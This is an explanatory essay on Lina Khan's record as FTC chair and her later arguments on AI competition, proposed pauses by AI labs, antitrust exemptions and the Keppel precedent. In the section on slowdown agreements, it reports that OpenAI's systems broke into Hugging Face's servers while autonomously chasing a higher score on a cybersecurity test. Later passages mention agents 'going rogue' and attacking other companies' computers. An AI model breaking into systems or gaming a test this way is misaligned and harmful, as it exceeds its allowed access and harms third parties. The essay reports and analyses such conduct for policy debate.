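### Her last 14 months as chair

On 25 January 2024 the commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information for a study under Section 6(b). The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In each, a cloud company had invested billions of dollars in a developer that needed its computing power. The commission asked for the contracts, the reasons behind them, and information on how much say the investors had in matters such as product releases. Fortune (2024) quoted Khan's fear that Microsoft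 might "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" in ways that harmed competition.

She later explained her reasoning to the economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Lina Khan on AI and More*. She saw AI as a stack of layers, from chips at the bottom up through cloud services, models, and apps. A company that monopolises one layer can pick winners in the others. The agency was hearing complaints about Nvidia and the large cloud companies, and it looked into whether investments gave those companies control over their partners' competitive decisions.

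FTC staff published their report on 17 January 2025, three days before Khan's time as chair ended. They found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue and some consultation and control rights, while the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers, and expose its confidential technology to its investor. An investor with a say over a model's release date could also affect how carefully the developer tests it, but the staff were studying competition rather than safety.

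The consumer protection cases were about false claims. In September 2024 the commission announced five of them as "Operation AI Comply". It accused DoNotPay of selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Three other businesses had allegedly promised customers easy income from online shops with the help of AI. The fifth, Rytr, sold a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews that weren't based on anyone's experience. This case came closest to Khan's idea that upstream firms should answer for misuse of their tools. Two Republican commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, later succeeded Khan as chair, and the commission cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025. A case from November 2024 did involve physical danger, since the commission accused Evolv Technologies of overstating how well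 its AI-powered scanners detected weapons at school entrances.

In July 2024 Khan told start-up founders in San Francisco that open-weight models could free them from relying on closed developers and cloud gatekeepers. She had been more guarded on *Hard Fork*, where she made an exception for national security.

The charitable interpretation of this record is that Khan kept to her mandate and left catastrophic risk to others, which is what she had told the podcast's hosts she did. She would probably have lost in court if she had stretched consumer protection law to cover human extinction.

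The less charitable interpretation is that someone who really believed in a 15 percent chance of extinction would have found something to do about it. A study under Section 6(b) requires no suspicion of lawbreaking, so the commission could have asked the leading labs how they tested for dangerous capabilities. Ferguson's commission did something similar in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested the safety of chatbots that act as companions. (Wright (2026), in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, credits Khan with that inquiry, but she had left about eight months earlier.)

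Khan could also have raised the danger in her speeches. Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan* (2024), a law firm's account of a talk she gave in March 2024, reports that she argued against "national champions", large firms that a government shields from some regulation because their industry is strategic. That is a question of industrial policy, so she was evidently willing to talk about matters outside her enforcement powers. The FTC's mandate therefore explains her choice of cases better than her choice of subjects. Her record as a whole is consistent with her thinking that the danger was real and that somebody else was dealing with it.

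### Competition as a safety measure

Two weeks after leaving the chair, Khan (2025) published *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* in response to the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had alarmed Silicon Valley. The investor Marc Andreessen had compared the model to the launch of Sputnik. Khan instead called it "the canary in the coal mine", a warning of what happens to an industry without enough competition. She later told Krugman that DeepSeek had come close to the American models while using computing power much more efficiently. Companies that sell cloud services have little reason to want efficient models.

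In the essay, Khan used Boeing as a cautionary example. The government let Boeing buy its last American rival, McDonnell Douglas, in the 1990s. She told Krugman that the lack of competition probably played a role in the later aircraft failures that killed people, though she acknowledged that Boeing's internal culture had changed too.

The Boeing example is an argument for competition, but many people who fear an AI catastrophe think competition makes AI dangerous, since a lab that stops to test its systems may fall behind one that does not. On that view, cheaper computing power and more open models would bring in more competitors and make a slowdown harder to arrange. Both mechanisms are plausible, because a monopolist can neglect safety when its customers have nowhere else to go, and a company in a close race can neglect it for lack of time. But competition can make aircraft safer because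 passengers and airlines can see that a plane has crashed and choose another manufacturer. It gives much weaker protection against a disaster that has never happened before and that would also kill people who never bought the product.

Khan and Krugman spoke in July 2026 about subscription traps, copyright, news publishers' loss of traffic, and technology executives' access to the White House. Khan warned against "extreme centralization" of AI systems and algorithms that help landlords and farm businesses collude on prices. Neither mentioned extinction or loss of control.

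### May the labs agree to slow down?

Antitrust enforcement could affect catastrophic risk directly if it stopped AI companies from agreeing to be careful. In November 2023 Mowshowitz called for an explicit exemption so that the labs could agree on a pause or shared precautions. Few people outside AI safety took much interest then, but by the summer of 2026 the labs were raising it themselves.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, especially those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Labs that share test results or warn each other about security flaws can still compete, so they have a good chance under the rule of reason. Labs that agree to stop training larger models are holding back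 a product, which a plaintiff would call a limit on output.

Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is itself unreasonable. The argument for an AI pause, that racing makes everyone less careful, looks a lot like the engineers' losing argument. Private plaintiffs can also recover three times their losses, so even a small chance of defeat may put a company's lawyers off a pause.

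In June 2026 Felstead (2026) warned on the legal site Lawfare that antitrust law might prevent the kind of pause Anthropic had just proposed. The company's research institute had written that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, provided that the labs could verify one another's compliance. Then OpenAI's systems broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while autonomously trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. The standard solution is a binding agreement, but one between competitors may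 violate antitrust law.

In September Amodei asked for antitrust permission to coordinate a slower pace. Within days, Ferguson called for everyone to be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He gave this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies took the request to both Congress and federal regulators.

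Many on the left shared Ferguson's suspicion. Alvaro Bedoya, a Democratic commissioner under Khan, wrote on 13 September that people should view any attempt to get round antitrust law in light of the industry's economics and the threat it faces from open models. Wright quotes him as calling the extinction warnings a "hyperbolic strawman" in the service of "a cartel of billionaire AI companies". In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that the labs might want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. A joint pause would let them cut spending on new models without losing ground to each other. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

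Bedoya claims that extinction is a strawman and that companies might use a safety agreement to protect their profits. The second claim could be true even if the danger is real and most of the people negotiating the agreement are sincere. In a loosely similar case in 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. The strawman claim is weaker, because many of the people who take the risk seriously have nothing to gain from a cartel. Khan, his former chair, had put the risk at 15 percent.

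Much depends on how broad an exemption would be. A law could allow the labs to agree only on specified precautions, with a government agency present and a ban on discussing prices or customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing principles can already identify genuine and narrowly tailored cooperation, or whether companies need clearer guidance. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers an antitrust suit from September that accuses the four companies of having already coordinated a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers.

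### Khan's post and the penny sweets

By the time Khan joined the argument, on the same Sunday as Bedoya, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had turned AI risk into a national controversy. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years on pre-training research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the letter led three senators with opposing views on AI to support one bill. Some retellings conflate Coxon's warning with the probability that made headlines. Coxon said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", but the estimate of more than 10 percent came from Evan Hubinger, as Wimbish and Dayen make clear. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* also attributes the number to an Anthropic employee other than Coxon.

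Khan offered no number of her own. She wrote that law enforcers could already charge companies and their CEOs for "creating and releasing dangerous, unvetted, or defective products", and that talk of new legal regimes should not distract from this. She also repeated her 2023 line that there is no AI exemption from existing law. Her new argument was that competition law could address the race itself, because an AI company might be using an unfair method of competition if it does something dangerous while knowing that this may compel its rivals to do the same. She quoted *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision, in support.

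Keppel made penny sweets. Some of its packs contained a few pieces with a coin hidden in the wrapper, so a lucky child got the sweet for free. The packs were popular with children and sold well in shops near schools. Competing manufacturers thought it wrong to teach children to gamble, and those who refused to copy the idea lost business. The FTC ordered Keppel to stop. An appeals court overturned the order, partly on the ground that any competitor was free to sell the same thing.

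The Supreme Court restored the order. Congress had written "unfair methods of competition" as an open category, and the justices refused to confine it to deception, monopoly or conduct already illegal. According to notes to a speech by Ferguson, which the FTC published, the broad wording came from Congress's anger at narrow interpretations of the Sherman Act. The justices also rejected the argument about copying. Keppel's rivals could keep their customers only by adopting "a practice which they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt", and a method that forces this choice on honest competitors is unfair even if it is not a crime.

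For Khan's purposes, skipping a safeguard is the equivalent of hiding the coin. Suppose a lab releases a powerful agent without adequate testing and wins customers by being first. Its rivals must then cut their own testing or lose business, even though they believe that doing so would endanger the public. The FTC could order the first lab to stop without proving that it had a monopoly or had made an agreement with anyone. Lab executives have supplied some of the evidence by saying publicly that the technology is dangerous and that competition makes it hard to slow down.

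The argument also implies that the labs do not need the exemption they requested. If an outside authority punishes any lab that presses ahead, the prisoner's dilemma disappears and the labs do not need to agree on anything among themselves. The argument is also consistent with Khan's Boeing example, because she can favour competition over price and quality while opposing competition over who takes the most risk.

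It is unclear how far *Keppel* would extend. Wright's article overstates the decision when it describes it as having outlawed the race to the bottom. The justices expressly declined to say that the FTC may ban every unethical practice, and the practice before them was a lottery for children, which society had condemned for generations. There is no comparably settled standard for how much testing a frontier model needs. If labs disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe to release, it is hard to say that all of them are under a moral compulsion not to release it.

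Later courts have also been less generous to the FTC. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against makers of petrol additives. It held that, without collusion, the agency had to show something oppressive about the conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason. An AI company would reply that selling a better product is a legitimate reason. Khan's commission adopted a much broader interpretation of Section 5 in a November 2022 policy statement, but such statements do not bind judges.

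The remedy is also modest, because in a case about unfair methods the FTC can order a company to stop but cannot fine it for a first offence. Khan's point about CEOs is better founded, although it rests on consumer protection law. In January 2023 her commission finalised an order over poor data security at Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, that applied to the chief executive personally, including in future jobs. A regulator could use *Keppel* against a specific, documented shortcut, such as releasing an agent that the developer knows will attack other companies' computers. It would be much harder to use against the decision to build superintelligence at all.

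### Old laws and new ones

Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the *Keppel* argument depends on the commission, and Khan does not trust the current commission. When ABC's George Stephanopoulos asked her on 4 October about the FTC's new investigation of OpenAI, she said to take it with "a huge grain of salt". She guessed that the administration might want political leverage over the company, and found it hard to believe that executives who dine at the White House would get a credible subpoena the next morning (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26*, 2026).

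In *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026) introduce a radio interview about Khan's latest opinion essay, which urged officials to use the many existing laws that could restrain the big AI companies. On ABC she also listed product liability, consumer protection, tort, cybersecurity and public nuisance laws. Stephanopoulos objected that AI executives do not intend their agents to go rogue. Khan answered that a company faces very serious questions if it sees a pattern of dangerous behaviour and keeps developing its agents in the same way without full guardrails. She compared this with the FTC's cases against companies that had neglected cybersecurity. The comparison works well for break-ins, which have victims and leave evidence. But most of the laws she listed, like the FTC's own penalties, take effect only after the harm.

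In November 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and others also tried to use existing law, suing under California's laws against unfair business practices. Those laws let private parties ask for an injunction, which a court can grant before the harm is done. But the plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which is awkward when the main harm is in the future.

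Khan has also called for new legislation. In the ABC interview, she dismissed a voluntary accord on self-policing that AI executives had signed at the White House and that President Trump called "morally" binding. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her as saying that "Congress needs to legislate", with railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as her precedents. Drug companies and nuclear plant operators need the government's permission before they start, which the FTC never had the power to require of AI companies. Two of her three examples therefore suggest licences for AI models, though Khan did not say that she wanted them.

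Khan does not appear to have publicly repeated or revised her 15 percent estimate. She came closest in that interview, where she placed AI in a line of technologies that were "potentially transformative, but also extremely risky, extremely dangerous".
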